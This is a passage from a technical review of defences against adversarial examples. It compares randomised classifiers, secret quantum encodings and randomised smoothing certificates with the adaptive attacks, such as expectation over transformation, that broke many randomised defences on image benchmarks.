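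For the red and blue inputs, the coin gives the label red with probability ½ beyond ±½ and never in between. With a threshold below ½, the resulting classifier labels everything beyond ±½ red, which is always right on the original inputs but always wrong under attack. With a threshold of ½ or more, the classifier labels everything blue and is right on half the inputs, with or without an attack. The coin's robust accuracy of 25% is the average of these two results, 0 and 50%, so the all-blue classifier beats it under attack. The all-blue classifier's clean accuracy is lower than the coin's, at 50% compared with 75%, but the theorem covers only performance under attack.

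This appears to contradict Pinot and colleagues, who found that a mixture can beat any deterministic classifier even with two labels. But unlike Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, they penalize the attacker.

The deterministic substitute may also be more complicated than the models it replaces. A random choice between networks is replaced by a weighted vote, which requires running every network on every input instead of just one. Random noise added to the input is replaced by a form of randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies and counts the votes. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes a general way to convert classifiers that add random noise into deterministic ones that retain their performance.

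With more than two labels, a classifier that makes random choices the attacker cannot predict can be more robust than any deterministic classifier. Suppose three equally common inputs have three different labels. The attacker can move any two of them to a shared point, but no point is within reach of all three. A deterministic classifier must give each shared point a single label, and an input is safe only if both of its shared points have its label. Because every two inputs share a point, at most one input can be safe, so robust accuracy cannot exceed one third. If the classifier instead chooses between the two competing labels at each shared point with equal probability, every attack fails half the time and robust accuracy is one half. This conflict cannot arise with only two labels, because two of the three inputs would have the same label.

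It is unclear how often real data have this structure. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) identify three structural conditions that data must meet for randomisation to help, and construct several datasets in which randomisation significantly lowers the best achievable error rate. These datasets are theoretical constructions, so they show that randomisation can help, but not how much it helps on photographs.

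### Secret quantum encodings

In the best-developed quantum version of the argument from secrecy, the defender hides the data from the attacker instead of varying the classifier. *Enhancing Quantum Adversarial Robustness by Randomized Encodings* (Gong, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) describes this defense using a scenario in which Alice prepares a quantum state and sends it to Bob to classify. Eve intercepts the state on the way and alters it with her own circuit.

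Alice and Bob share a codebook of circuits, called encoders. Alice picks an encoder E at random, applies it to the state and tells Bob which one she used. Bob applies the reverse circuit, written E†, before he classifies. If Eve, the attacker, does nothing, the two circuits cancel exactly and the classifier is as accurate as it would be without them. This is an advantage over depolarising noise, which weakens the signal even without an attack. If Eve applies an operation U, Bob's classifier receives the original state altered by E†UE. Eve controls U, but without knowing E she cannot predict the effect of E†UE.

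The proof concerns an attacker who starts from a circuit that does nothing and adjusts its parameters by following gradients. The encoder E must be drawn from a unitary 2-design, a set of circuits with the same averages and variances as the set of all possible quantum operations. About n² gates are enough to build such an encoder for n qubits. If the attacker makes a small change generated by an operator A, its effect after decoding depends on E†AE. The average of E†AE over all encoders in the set is a multiple of the identity, which has no effect on the state, so the average gradient is zero.

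An average of zero could still hide large gradients of opposite sign, so the second step of the proof bounds the variance:

Var ≤ 2 Tr(A²) · Tr(ρH²) / (d² − 1)

Here ρ is the input state, H represents the classifier and its measurement, and d = 2ⁿ is the dimension of the system. The bound is small because a random direction in a space this large is almost perpendicular to the direction that would change the label. For an ordinary rotation of one qubit and a measurement scored as +1 or −1, the variance is at most about 2/d. A typical gradient is then at most about 0.04 with 10 qubits, 0.001 with 20 and 0.00000004 with 50. Physicists call a landscape this flat a barren plateau.

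Gong and colleagues also argue that the gradient shrinks faster than the perturbation needed to fool a large classifier. Earlier work put that perturbation at the order of 1/√d, and they compare it with the gradient's variance, which is of order 1/d. But the typical size of a gradient is the square root of its variance, so for ordinary rotations the gradient shrinks at the same rate as the perturbation.

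A second theorem covers a less resource-intensive encoder that scrambles small blocks of qubits separately. With blocks of m qubits, the bound on the variance shrinks as (2ᵐ − 1)^(−n/m), which is still exponential in n for blocks of two or more qubits. The proof assumes that every elementary operation in the attack acts on all the blocks. Gong and colleagues consider this reasonable, but it excludes one of the simplest attacks, rotating a single qubit.

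They checked both results by simulating classifiers with four to fourteen qubits that identify the phase of a magnetic model. The variance fell exponentially for both kinds of encoder. However, they measured only the gradients and did not test whether an attack could change the label.

The same paper proposes a secret error-correcting code against attacks that alter individual qubits. Such a code spreads each logical qubit over several physical ones and can repair an error in one of them. If Eve does not know which physical qubits belong together, her changes rarely hit the same group twice. For a five-qubit code, the theorem implies that altering 0.1% of the physical qubits affects at most 0.02% of the logical ones, with at least 90% probability. If she alters 1% of the physical qubits, the bound rises to 2%, so it no longer shows any benefit. The code must stay secret because, as Gong and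 colleagues point out, if Eve knows it, the code and the classifier together form a larger classifier, which their analysis shows to be more vulnerable.

These defences only work if the attack comes after the encoding. If somebody alters a photograph before Alice turns it into a quantum state, she encodes the altered version, Bob decodes it perfectly, and the classifier receives the image the attacker intended. Winderl and colleagues left the method out of their experiments for this reason. Randomised encoding protects quantum data against tampering in transit, but it does not protect against images altered beforehand, like the panda.

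### A mask or a key

Even for quantum data, adversarial examples can remain when the gradient vanishes. Suppose an operation W fools the classifier without an encoder. If an encoder E is added, the attacker can get the same result by applying EWE†, which decodes to W and is exactly as close to the identity as W is. Every adversarial example therefore survives the encoding, at the same distance.

This looks like gradient masking, which has a poor record. Razavi-Far and colleagues warn that adaptive attacks can get past masked gradients in quantum models as they have in classical ones. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke a defence that randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers had dismissed an attack over a larger range of random choices as computationally impossible, but Athalye and colleagues succeeded by optimising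 over the distribution of those choices.

Proponents reply that a secret encoder works like a cryptographic key. A cipher can be secure even though anyone with the key can read the message, and Eve likewise has to know E to construct EWE†. Averaging over the possible encoders does not help her either, because the encoders of a 2-design share no weakness that one perturbation could exploit, and their average gradient is exactly zero. Random resizing does leave such a weakness, because a resized panda is still recognisably the same picture, so one perturbation can work for most sizes.

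Twirling, a standard property of 2-designs, strengthens the reply. If Alice draws a fresh secret encoder for every shot, any operation that Eve applies to each shot separately has the same average effect as depolarising noise. For example, if she rotates one qubit by 0.2 radians, the noise strength p is about 0.01. Such noise leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so Eve can make the classifier less certain but cannot steer it towards a wrong label. This argument does not depend on gradients, so it also covers attackers who do not use them.

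The key must meet the same conditions as the hidden coin. If Eve reads Alice's message about the encoder before she attacks, the protection is gone. Gong and colleagues suggest that Alice and Bob agree on the codebook through quantum key distribution or teleportation, but the choice of encoder for each state must be secret too. Any random numbers that Eve cannot predict would work for that choice. Razavi-Far and colleagues describe the scheme as an obstacle to white-box attackers, which is true only if attackers who otherwise know the whole model do not know which encoder is in use.

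Reusing an encoder is also risky if Eve can see Bob's results. She could then try small changes and measure their effect. The number of shots she needs for each parameter is roughly one divided by the variance of the gradient, which is about 500 for 10 qubits and 8,000 for 14, the largest system simulated. Both are quite feasible, but 50 qubits would require more than 10¹⁴ shots.

### What an adaptive test would require

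A convincing test would give the attacker the classifier, the codebook and the probability of each encoder, and withhold only which encoder was drawn. It would report robust accuracy at a stated budget, because the size of the gradients is weak evidence of whether the label can change. The attacker should be free to start from circuits other than the identity, use methods without gradients, and optimise over many encoders at once. Separate runs should let the attacker reuse an encoder and observe the results, to measure how quickly the attacker can identify it.

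The test would also need two comparisons. In the first, the attacker knows the encoder, which should restore the attack's full strength if the protection comes from secrecy. In the second, random perturbations of the same size replace the attack. If the scheme works as intended, an attacker who doesn't know the encoder should do no better than random perturbations.

Gong and colleagues did not run such a test, and they leave an experimental demonstration to future work. *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning and Defense Strategies* (Yocam, Rizi and colleagues, 2024) still lists adaptive attacks as a direction for future research. In their 2026 survey, Razavi-Far and colleagues mention no such test in their account of randomised encoding, and they describe quantum-specific defences in general as demonstrated largely in theory and small-scale experiments. A first test would not need quantum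 hardware, because the fourteen-qubit systems that Gong and colleagues simulated are small enough to attack on an ordinary computer.

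## The view that averaging over noise protects, whatever produces the noise

Randomised smoothing needs much less secrecy than a hidden coin or a secret encoder, which protects a model only as long as the attacker cannot find out the result of the draw. The defender makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the label with the most votes. A small change to the input can alter some of the votes, but a theorem limits how many, even if the attacker knows the model and the type of noise. On this view, noise from a quantum device protects exactly as well as noise from an ordinary chip if both have the same distribution.

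### From privacy to a vote

The first guarantee of this kind came from differential privacy. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treated an image as a database and its pixels as the records. A randomised scoring function A is (ε, δ)-private if, for any two images x and x′ within a set distance of each other and any set S of outputs,

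P(A(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(x′) ∈ S) + δ

The term δ allows for rare outputs whose probabilities differ by more than the factor e^ε, which is unavoidable with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. Lecuyer and colleagues prove that each label's average score obeys the same inequality. A single noisy run can give almost any result, but the average over all possible noise is a fixed number for each image, and an attacker can move it only so far. The label is therefore safe if

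top average > e^(2ε) · runner-up's average + (1 + e^ε) · δ

The condition that Du and colleagues later derived for noisy quantum classifiers has the same form, without the δ.

The noise can go into the image or into an early layer of the network. Later computation cannot weaken the guarantee, so the remaining layers can have any design. This allowed Lecuyer and colleagues to certify predictions of Google's Inception network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, when other certified defences had handled only small networks.

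### The radius and why it holds

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, dropped differential privacy and found the exact limit for Gaussian noise. They start with any base classifier f and add an independent Gaussian draw of width σ to every number in the input. Let pA be the probability that f gives the noisy input its most likely label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier returns the most likely label, and keeps returning it for every change whose straight-line (ℓ2) length is less than

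R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area under it to the left. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33, and for p = 0.01 it is −2.33. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a change of length 1 could move a single value across its whole range, or 1,000 values by about eight brightness steps each. For the same votes, the usual differential-privacy formula for Gaussian noise guarantees only about 0.28.

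The proof considers the worst classifier consistent with the known votes. Suppose there are two labels, and we know only that f labels 99% of the noisy copies correctly. An attacker who shifts the input shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. The shift does the most damage when f mislabels exactly the points beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. For 1% of the cloud to lie beyond it, the boundary must be 2.33σ from the centre, or 1.16 when σ is 0.5. If the attacker moves the input by 0.5, at least 91% of the copies still get the right label. After a move of 1.0, at least 63% do, and the vote cannot tie until the move reaches 1.16. Weber and colleagues' guarantee for quantum classifiers uses the same kind of argument, with quantum states in place of clouds of noise.

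Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed without more information about f, because for any change longer than the radius, some base classifier with the same votes would give the wrong label. The theorem holds for every f, including one that is itself random, so f could be a quantum classifier that returns one label per shot.

### Estimating the vote

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large neural network, so the operator has to estimate it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues first classify 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label. They then classify 100,000 new copies to calculate a lower limit for pA that is wrong at most 0.1% of the time. If the limit is above one half, they set pB to one minus the limit and return the radius. Otherwise they abstain. The second batch has to be new because random variation in the first batch has already influenced the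 choice of label.

In the example above, if 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, sampling error reduces the certified radius only from 1.16 to about 1.15. If 990 of 1,000 agree, the radius falls to about 0.99.

Proving a larger radius takes far more noisy copies. Even if all n copies agree, a small share of all possible copies could still be misclassified. If the proof is allowed to be wrong with probability α, the largest provable radius is therefore σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). At α = 0.1%, that is 1.5σ for 100 copies, 3.2σ for 10,000, 3.8σ for 100,000 and still only about 4.3σ for a million.

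The certificate applies to the ideal vote over all possible noise, and the guarantee is slightly weaker for a vote over a finite sample. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker who stays inside the certified radius can still push the vote close to a tie, so the system often abstains. An operator who cannot tolerate frequent abstentions would have to certify a smaller radius, within which the vote keeps a clear winner.

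### What the attacker may know

The ideal smoothed classifier averages over all possible noise, so it has only one answer for each input. The theorem holds even if an attacker knows the network, the noise width and every label the smoothed classifier would give. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) expresses smoothing guarantees in a general form that compares two probability distributions, applies to every classifier and does not include the physical source of the noise.

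However, the samples must follow the stated distribution and be independent of one another and of the input. If the operator calculates with σ = 0.5 but the generator delivers noise with σ = 0.4, the reported radius is 1.16 when the true one is about 0.93. Someone who can tamper with the generator could cause this error on purpose.

Rounding also causes errors, because the theorem assumes exact real numbers while computers store rounded ones. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) corrects for this with two procedures that run once, before certification begins, and reduce neither speed nor accuracy.

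The noise draws must be independent of the input, which means the attacker must choose the input without knowing the draws. To save time, an operator might generate one set of noise vectors and reuse it for every query. If the attacker knows this set, the vote becomes an ordinary deterministic classifier, which the theorem does not cover.

Suppose the base classifier's errors fall in small, scattered pockets, so that it mislabels 1% of the noisy copies of any image near the original. The ideal vote is then 99 to 1 for the correct label everywhere nearby. Suppose also that the operator always uses the same three noise vectors. An altered image fools the classifier if at least two of its three noisy copies are mislabeled, which happens for roughly one candidate in 3,400 if the errors are independent. The attacker can test thousands of candidates privately and submit one that works every time.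 If the operator drew new noise for each query, that image would succeed only about once in 3,400 attempts.

With 100 fixed vectors, an attacker can follow gradients, although blind search would be hopeless. The attacker can adjust about 150,000 numbers in an ImageNet picture and needs to flip only 51 votes. A general proof against this is impossible because Cohen and colleagues' theorem assumes nothing about f, so f might have tiny regions of error exactly where the 100 copies of some altered image will land. Those regions would barely affect the ideal vote but would make the actual vote unanimously wrong. Similar regions could also make the system certify a label that the ideal classifier would not give.

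A fixed set of noise draws is less of a problem for researchers who measure certified accuracy on test images chosen in advance. Each certificate still has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, although an unlucky set may make many certificates wrong at once. A deployed system can avoid the problem by drawing the noise after the input arrives. Cohen and colleagues' procedure draws new noise on every call, but this helps only if the attacker cannot predict the draws. Smoothing therefore needs some unpredictability, but only until the input is fixed, and the operator could publish all the draws afterwards without weakening the result.

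### What smoothing costs

Noise makes images harder to recognise. The base network has to train on noisy images, and more noise brings larger radii but lower accuracy on clean images. Cohen and colleagues measured certified accuracy, the share of test images that get the correct label with a certified radius of at least the stated size. For ImageNet, they report these results with the best noise width for each radius:

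| Noise width σ | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

Certified accuracy can mislead on its own. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) points out that a classifier that always gives the same label has an unlimited certified radius. On CIFAR-10, it would have 10% certified accuracy at every radius.

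*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares earlier methods on CIFAR-10 using the ℓ1 distance, the sum of all the changes to pixel values. With Lecuyer and colleagues' Laplace noise and no noise during training, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 10.6%, close to the 10% a classifier would get by always giving the same answer. Training on noisy images raised it to 55.7%. The shape of the noise also made a large difference. At a radius of 3.0, the network trained on noisy images reached only 6.4%, while a method with uniform noise reached 29.2%.

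Sampling is also slow. Certification took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on a single graphics card. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images at that speed would take more than 1,500 hours. Prediction without certification is much faster, because 100 noisy copies are often enough. On ImageNet it took Cohen and colleagues 0.15 seconds per image, and the system abstained on 12% of images.

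*LipNeXt* (2026) argues that smoothing is unsuitable for security-critical uses, because a small share of its certificates may be false and reducing that share would require many more samples. The second part of this objection is weaker than it looks, because when all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, cutting the permitted error rate from one in a thousand to one in a billion lowers the largest provable radius only from 3.8σ to 3.5σ. *LipNeXt*'s alternative does have an advantage. It mathematically limits how fast the network's output can change as its input changes, so its certificates don't depend on chance and need no random numbers, quantum or otherwise.

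The most serious limit concerns the budget that most attack tests use, which caps the change to each pixel value (ℓ∞). If an attacker changes all d numbers in an image by the same amount c, the ℓ2 length of the change is c√d. A certified ℓ2 radius R therefore protects against changes of only R/√d per value. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with Gaussian noise, nothing beyond the ℓ2 ball can be certified from the votes alone, so improving this bound would require further information about f.

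A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers, so a radius of 1.16 protects against changes of about 5/255 to each number. Protection at the usual budget of 8/255 would require a radius of 1.74. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so the same radius protects against changes of less than one brightness step. Protection at 8/255 would require a radius of 12.2. Proving that radius with 100,000 samples would require a σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the whole range from black to white.

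Cohen and colleagues answer a related worry by noting that larger images tolerate more noise. Averaging blocks of four by four pixels, for example, reduces the noise to a quarter of its width. If a picture with four times the resolution in each direction tolerates four times as much noise, then R and √d grow together and the protection per pixel stays the same. However, their certified accuracy on ImageNet has already fallen to 12% at a radius of 3.0, which is far short of 12.2.

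### Certified results in 2025 and 2026

Most of the progress since 2019 has come from better base classifiers, with Cohen and colleagues' formula unchanged. One successful approach uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, to clean each noisy copy before an ordinary classifier labels it for the vote. The certificate remains valid because the theorem allows any base classifier f, and f can include the denoiser.

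Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, find that the denoiser misestimates the noise and produces images unlike those the classifier was trained on. They search for the noise that makes this mismatch most harmful and train the classifier on the resulting images. They report the best certified ℓ2 results to date on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

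*Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) combines denoising and classification in one network. The network learns to give clean and noisy versions of an image similar internal representations, and then needs only one pass per noisy copy. On ImageNet, its certified accuracy is 5.3% higher on average than that of the earlier diffusion method, and up to 11.6% higher at large radii, with about one 85th of the computation. Some diffusion methods are extremely slow. Lei and colleagues needed 52 minutes to certify one ImageNet image with one of them, using only 10,000 noisy copies.

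*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, another recent paper, replaces the sampling with a formula that approximates the effect of the noise. It reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and certification almost ten times as fast.

Park and colleagues instead train a second network to predict the result of the vote from the clean image in a single pass. Its certified accuracy is within 0.84 percentage points of sampling with up to 10,000 copies, and the savings from skipping the sampling make up for the extra training after about 100,000 queries. But they calibrate the predictor on inputs drawn at random from the same distribution as the test images, and the guarantee holds for new inputs drawn in the same way. An attacker chooses the input deliberately and could look for an altered image on which the second network is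 wrong, which the proof does not rule out. Standard smoothing is slower, but its guarantee applies to every input, including one chosen by an attacker.

### Circuit noise as smoothing

*Certifiably Robust Encoding Schemes* proves that, for a broad class of ways to encode data, adding suitable noise to a quantum circuit is equivalent to averaging the noiseless classifier's output over noisy versions of the input.

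For example, suppose a single-qubit circuit starts with an equal combination of 0 and 1 and encodes a number x by rotating the phase between them by x radians. Phase damping, a type of noise that blurs this phase, multiplies the phase signal by a fixed factor below 1. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to x has the same average effect, with a factor of e^(−σ²/2). Phase damping that removes 12% of the signal therefore changes every measurement probability exactly as Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 radians would. If the noisy classifier gives the top label a probability of 0.9, Cohen and colleagues' formula guarantees that this label stays on top for changes to x of up to 0.64 radians.

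Random numbers from an ordinary computer could replace the circuit noise, which supports the view that averaging provides the protection. This does not show that a quantum classifier needs either source of randomness. For a noiseless qubit with the same score of 0.9, Weber and colleagues' guarantee reaches about 53° (0.93 radians).

The equivalence also depends on matching the noise to the encoding. *Quadratic Advantage with Quantum Randomized Smoothing Applied to Time-Series Analysis* (Franco, Kempkes and colleagues, 2024) compares common combinations of noise and encoding and finds that many have no sensible interpretation in terms of the original data. In basis encoding, for instance, each string of bits has its own quantum state. Bit-flip noise then turns one string into another, and a designer can restrict it to nearby strings. Depolarising noise gives every possible string a small probability,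 however different from the input, so a certificate based on it provides little information about small changes.

### Faster smoothing on a quantum computer

A quantum computer might also reduce the amount of sampling needed. Sahdev and Kumar proposed this in 2023 with a method called QuAdRo, which Franco and colleagues later applied to time series. To halve the error in pA, ordinary sampling needs four times as many copies, while the quantum method needs only about twice as many runs of the classifier, a quadratic improvement.

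*Discrete Randomized Smoothing Meets Quantum Computing* (Wollschläger, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) describes a version for inputs made of bits. The computer first prepares a superposition of all possible noisy copies of the input, each weighted according to its probability. The classifier, running as a quantum circuit, then marks the copies it assigns to the label in question. This marking, combined with a reflection about the original superposition, rotates the state by 2θ, where sin²θ is the total probability of the marked copies. Phase estimation then measures the angle, and the operator calculates the certified radius from it as usual.

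The quantum method's only advantage is that it takes less computing time. An ordinary computer with enough time to check every possible noisy copy would get the same certificate. Because the superposition contains every copy at once, there is no list of random draws that an attacker could learn or predict. The only randomness comes from measuring the angle, and repeated measurements reduce the risk of error.

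Wollschläger and colleagues simulated the method on small problems. In one, a classifier decided whether a 16-by-16 black-and-white image showed the digit 4, and the attacker could alter only 17 of the pixels. That leaves 131,072 possible versions of each image, few enough that the researchers could check them all and compare the estimates with the exact answer. Across 50 images, if the quantum method needs N runs for a given accuracy, ordinary sampling needs about N^1.92, close to the predicted N². But the quantum method's error was larger than ordinary sampling's at the sizes they tested, so the advantage is an extrapolation. Their algorithm also repeats the phase estimation about 120 times to keep the error rate at 0.1%, and this repetition offsets much of the gain on small problems.

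They also criticise the original proposal by Sahdev and Kumar. A quantum computer can represent Gaussian noise only on a grid of discrete values, so QuAdRo's lower limit for pA holds for the grid version and might be higher than the true value, which would make the certificate false. The version for bits avoids this problem but covers fewer kinds of attack. Both versions require basis encoding, which rules out the more compact encodings that most quantum classifiers use. Winderl and colleagues left QuAdRo out of their experiments because phase estimation is not feasible on today's noisy hardware, and smoothing a quantum neural network would require nesting one phase estimation inside another.

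## The view that randomised defences fail against attackers who adapt

Randomised smoothing comes with a proof, but most randomised defences are supported only by test results. Sceptics point out that many of these defences did well in their designers' tests and then lost most of their robust accuracy to attackers who took the randomness into account. Such attackers do not have to predict any random draw. They can find a change to the input that works for most draws, or submit the same input until a favourable draw comes up.

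### Attacking the average

Suppose a model makes a random draw r each time it classifies an input. The attacker cannot know r in advance, so the natural goal is to raise the average loss over all possible draws. This method is called expectation over transformation (EOT). The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so the attacker runs the defence n times and computes

∇ₓ E[L(f_r(x), y)] ≈ (1/n) · (∇ₓL(f_r₁(x), y) + … + ∇ₓL(f_rₙ(x), y))

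The random error in this estimate shrinks with the square root of n, so 100 draws reduce it tenfold. Suppose the true average gradient for one pixel is +1 and a single draw typically misses it by 3. If the errors follow a bell curve, an attacker who relies on one draw will push the pixel in the wrong direction 37% of the time. With 100 draws, the chance of this falls below 1 in 2,000.

The source of the random numbers makes no difference to this calculation. The law of large numbers applies to independent draws from a fixed distribution with finite variance, and a good quantum generator supplies such draws. The attacker does not need a quantum device, because they do the averaging on their own copy of the model, where an ordinary pseudorandom generator can draw from the same distribution.

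Noise inside a quantum circuit is no harder for an attacker to deal with. In *Decoherence as Defence and the Magnitude of Noise Regularisation*, Filardo (2026) calculates that depolarising noise multiplies the gradient by a fixed positive factor. With p = 0.4 (as Du and colleagues define p) on every qubit after each of three layers, the factor is 0.6³, or about 0.22. FGSM and PGD usually use only the sign of the gradient, which this factor does not change, so an attacker who can calculate the gradient takes the same step as without noise. An attacker who has to estimate the gradient from measurements needs about 21 times as many shots for the same relative precision.

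EOT finds the perturbation that works best on average, but that perturbation may still be weak if none works for most random draws. In the hidden-coin example, each perturbation fools only one of the two classifiers, so an attacker using EOT cannot succeed more than 50% of the time. Randomised quantum encodings are designed to leave no shared weakness. The sceptics' case therefore depends on whether the random versions of real defences share weaknesses, and there is extensive evidence on that question.

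### The defences of 2018

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference that were claimed, without proof, to resist white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partially. Their attacker knew each defence's design and the distribution of its random choices, but not the choices themselves.

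One of the defences, stochastic activation pruning, randomly switches off some neurons in each layer, with odds that depend on how active each neuron is. Its designers had tested it only with attacks that take a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues took many steps, averaged ten draws at each step, and fixed a numerical fault that made the gradients explode. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 9% at a budget of 0.015 (about four brightness steps) and 0% at 0.031 (about eight). They give no earlier figure for accuracy under attack, but their network classified 95% of clean images correctly without pruning, and only slightly fewer with it.

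The random resizing defence enlarges a 299-by-299 image to a random size below 331 by 331 and places it at a random position on a blank 331-by-331 background. Its designers' strongest attack left it with 32.8% accuracy on images it had originally classified correctly. That attack optimised over a small, fixed set of sizes and positions, and its perturbations did not carry over to others. Using expectation over transformation (EOT), Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to 0.0% at a perturbation budget of 0.031. They counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image ten times out of ten, so their perturbations would also have defeated a majority vote.

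The defence chooses among only 12,528 combinations of size and position, which takes fewer than 14 bits of randomness per image. The attack's adversarial examples worked for nearly all of these combinations, so the attacker did not need to guess which one would be used, and better random bits would not have helped.

A third defence removed pixels at random and filled in the gaps, or rebuilt the image from patches of clean images. Its designers attributed its robustness to the attacker's ignorance of the random draws, and reported more than 60% accuracy under their strongest attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced the strongest version's accuracy to 0% by using EOT and an approximation for the steps that have no usable gradient.

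They also listed five warning signs of gradient masking:

- A single-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with an unlimited budget sometimes fails.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient methods miss.
- A larger budget does not make attacks more successful.

Researchers then began to treat the absence of these signs as evidence that a defence was sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that the list does not cover every case, so a defence can pass and still be masking its gradients. They single out defences that inject noise into the network, and write that the apparent robustness of these defences often comes mainly from gradient masking.

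### Defences already tested against adaptive attacks

By 2020 the evaluations of nearly all new defences included some kind of adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen of these defences from leading conferences and still substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Several were randomised, and their designers had usually tried to account for the randomness but had done so in the wrong place.

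Mixup Inference, for example, blends the input with 15 randomly chosen images that the model labels differently from the input, and averages the model's scores for the blends. Its designers reported roughly 57% accuracy under an adaptive attack that ran several separate attacks and averaged the finished perturbations. However, each of those attacks had followed a noisy gradient and mostly failed, so their average was unlikely to succeed. Tramèr and colleagues instead ran the complete mixing procedure at every step of the attack. Accuracy fell to 43.9%, almost the same as the 42.5% that the underlying network achieves without mixing.

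ME-Net deletes a large share of an image's pixels at random and reconstructs the picture from the rest. The designers' attack, which used one random draw per step, left a standard version with 35% accuracy and an adversarially trained version with 50%. Averaging over 40 draws per step lowered these figures to 15% and 32%. Adversarial training without ME-Net does better than the second figure, giving the same type of network more than 40%. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that the attack used during training was too weak for the network to learn much from it. The standard version remained hard to fool even with the random step removed, so they attributed its remaining robustness to training on reconstructed images.

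Averaging over the noise is not always enough to defeat a randomised defence. One defence tries to detect adversarial examples by adding noise to an input and checking whether the model's scores shift suspiciously. Its designers tested it with EOT and reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. The designers' attack made the model extremely confident in the wrong label, which was itself suspicious. Tramèr and colleagues instead imitated the scores of an ordinary image from another class, while still averaging over the noise. Their attack fooled the classifier every time without being detected.

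A speech-recognition defence in the same collection transcribes a random portion of each recording and compares the result with the transcript of the whole. The portion can be any length between 20% and 80% of the recording, but an attack designed for three lengths also worked for the others. The attacker needed a median change of 46 units in the sound wave, on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 for an undefended system. Adaptive attacks have also broken many defences for language models.

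### More and stranger transformations

One response to these failures was to add much more randomness. Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) applies randomly chosen image transformations, such as blurring, compression and colour changes, in random order and with random settings. Its designers reported robust accuracy 24 times as high as that of earlier defences. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) rebuilt BaRT and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, against perturbations of up to 16/255.

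The original evaluation had a weakness unrelated to randomness. Some transformations have no usable gradient, so the designers trained a small neural network to imitate each one and used that network's gradients instead. Each output pixel in these networks depends only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, so they cannot imitate a crop, which may move pixels much further across a 224-by-224 image. BaRT's accuracy under this attack was 52.3%. It fell to 36.5% when Sitawarin and colleagues treated the transformations as if they did nothing, and to 25.2% when they used exact gradients wherever these exist.

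They then tried to build the best defence of this kind they could. They started from 33 transformations, all with usable gradients, and tuned the settings automatically for robustness. The standard EOT attack made it look strong, but a better attack did not:

| Attack on the tuned defence | Accuracy on Imagenette (budget 16/255) | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (budget 8/255) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 81.1% |
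| AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, with averaging | 85.5% | 61.1% |
| Standard EOT | 70.8% | 33.8% |
| New attack by Sitawarin and colleagues | 6.3% | 29.9% |

The new attack still averages over random draws but makes better use of each one. It averages the model's raw scores before calculating the loss, gives more weight to gradients that pass through the network's shortcut connections, and combines each step with a running record of earlier steps. The first two changes alone would have left accuracy on Imagenette at 51%, and the third alone at 23%.

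All three changes reduce the gradient noise or its effect on the attack. For well-behaved problems, the attacker's remaining error after T steps is on the order of 1/T + σ/√T, where σ measures the spread of the gradient estimates. Once the second term dominates, halving σ reduces the error about as much as quadrupling the number of steps. Among the methods compared, the attacks with the least gradient noise were the strongest.

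These results also limit how far EOT can be trusted as a test. The 70.8% came from a recognised adaptive attack, but the true figure was at most 6.3%. The randomness did slow the new attack, which needed more than a thousand steps before the accuracy levelled off, whereas ten are enough to get close to the best result against an ordinary network. But for a white-box attacker, the extra steps only add computing time. For comparison, a deterministic network with ordinary adversarial training kept 37.1% accuracy on Imagenette and 45.3% on CIFAR-10.

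### Why the randomness loses its effect

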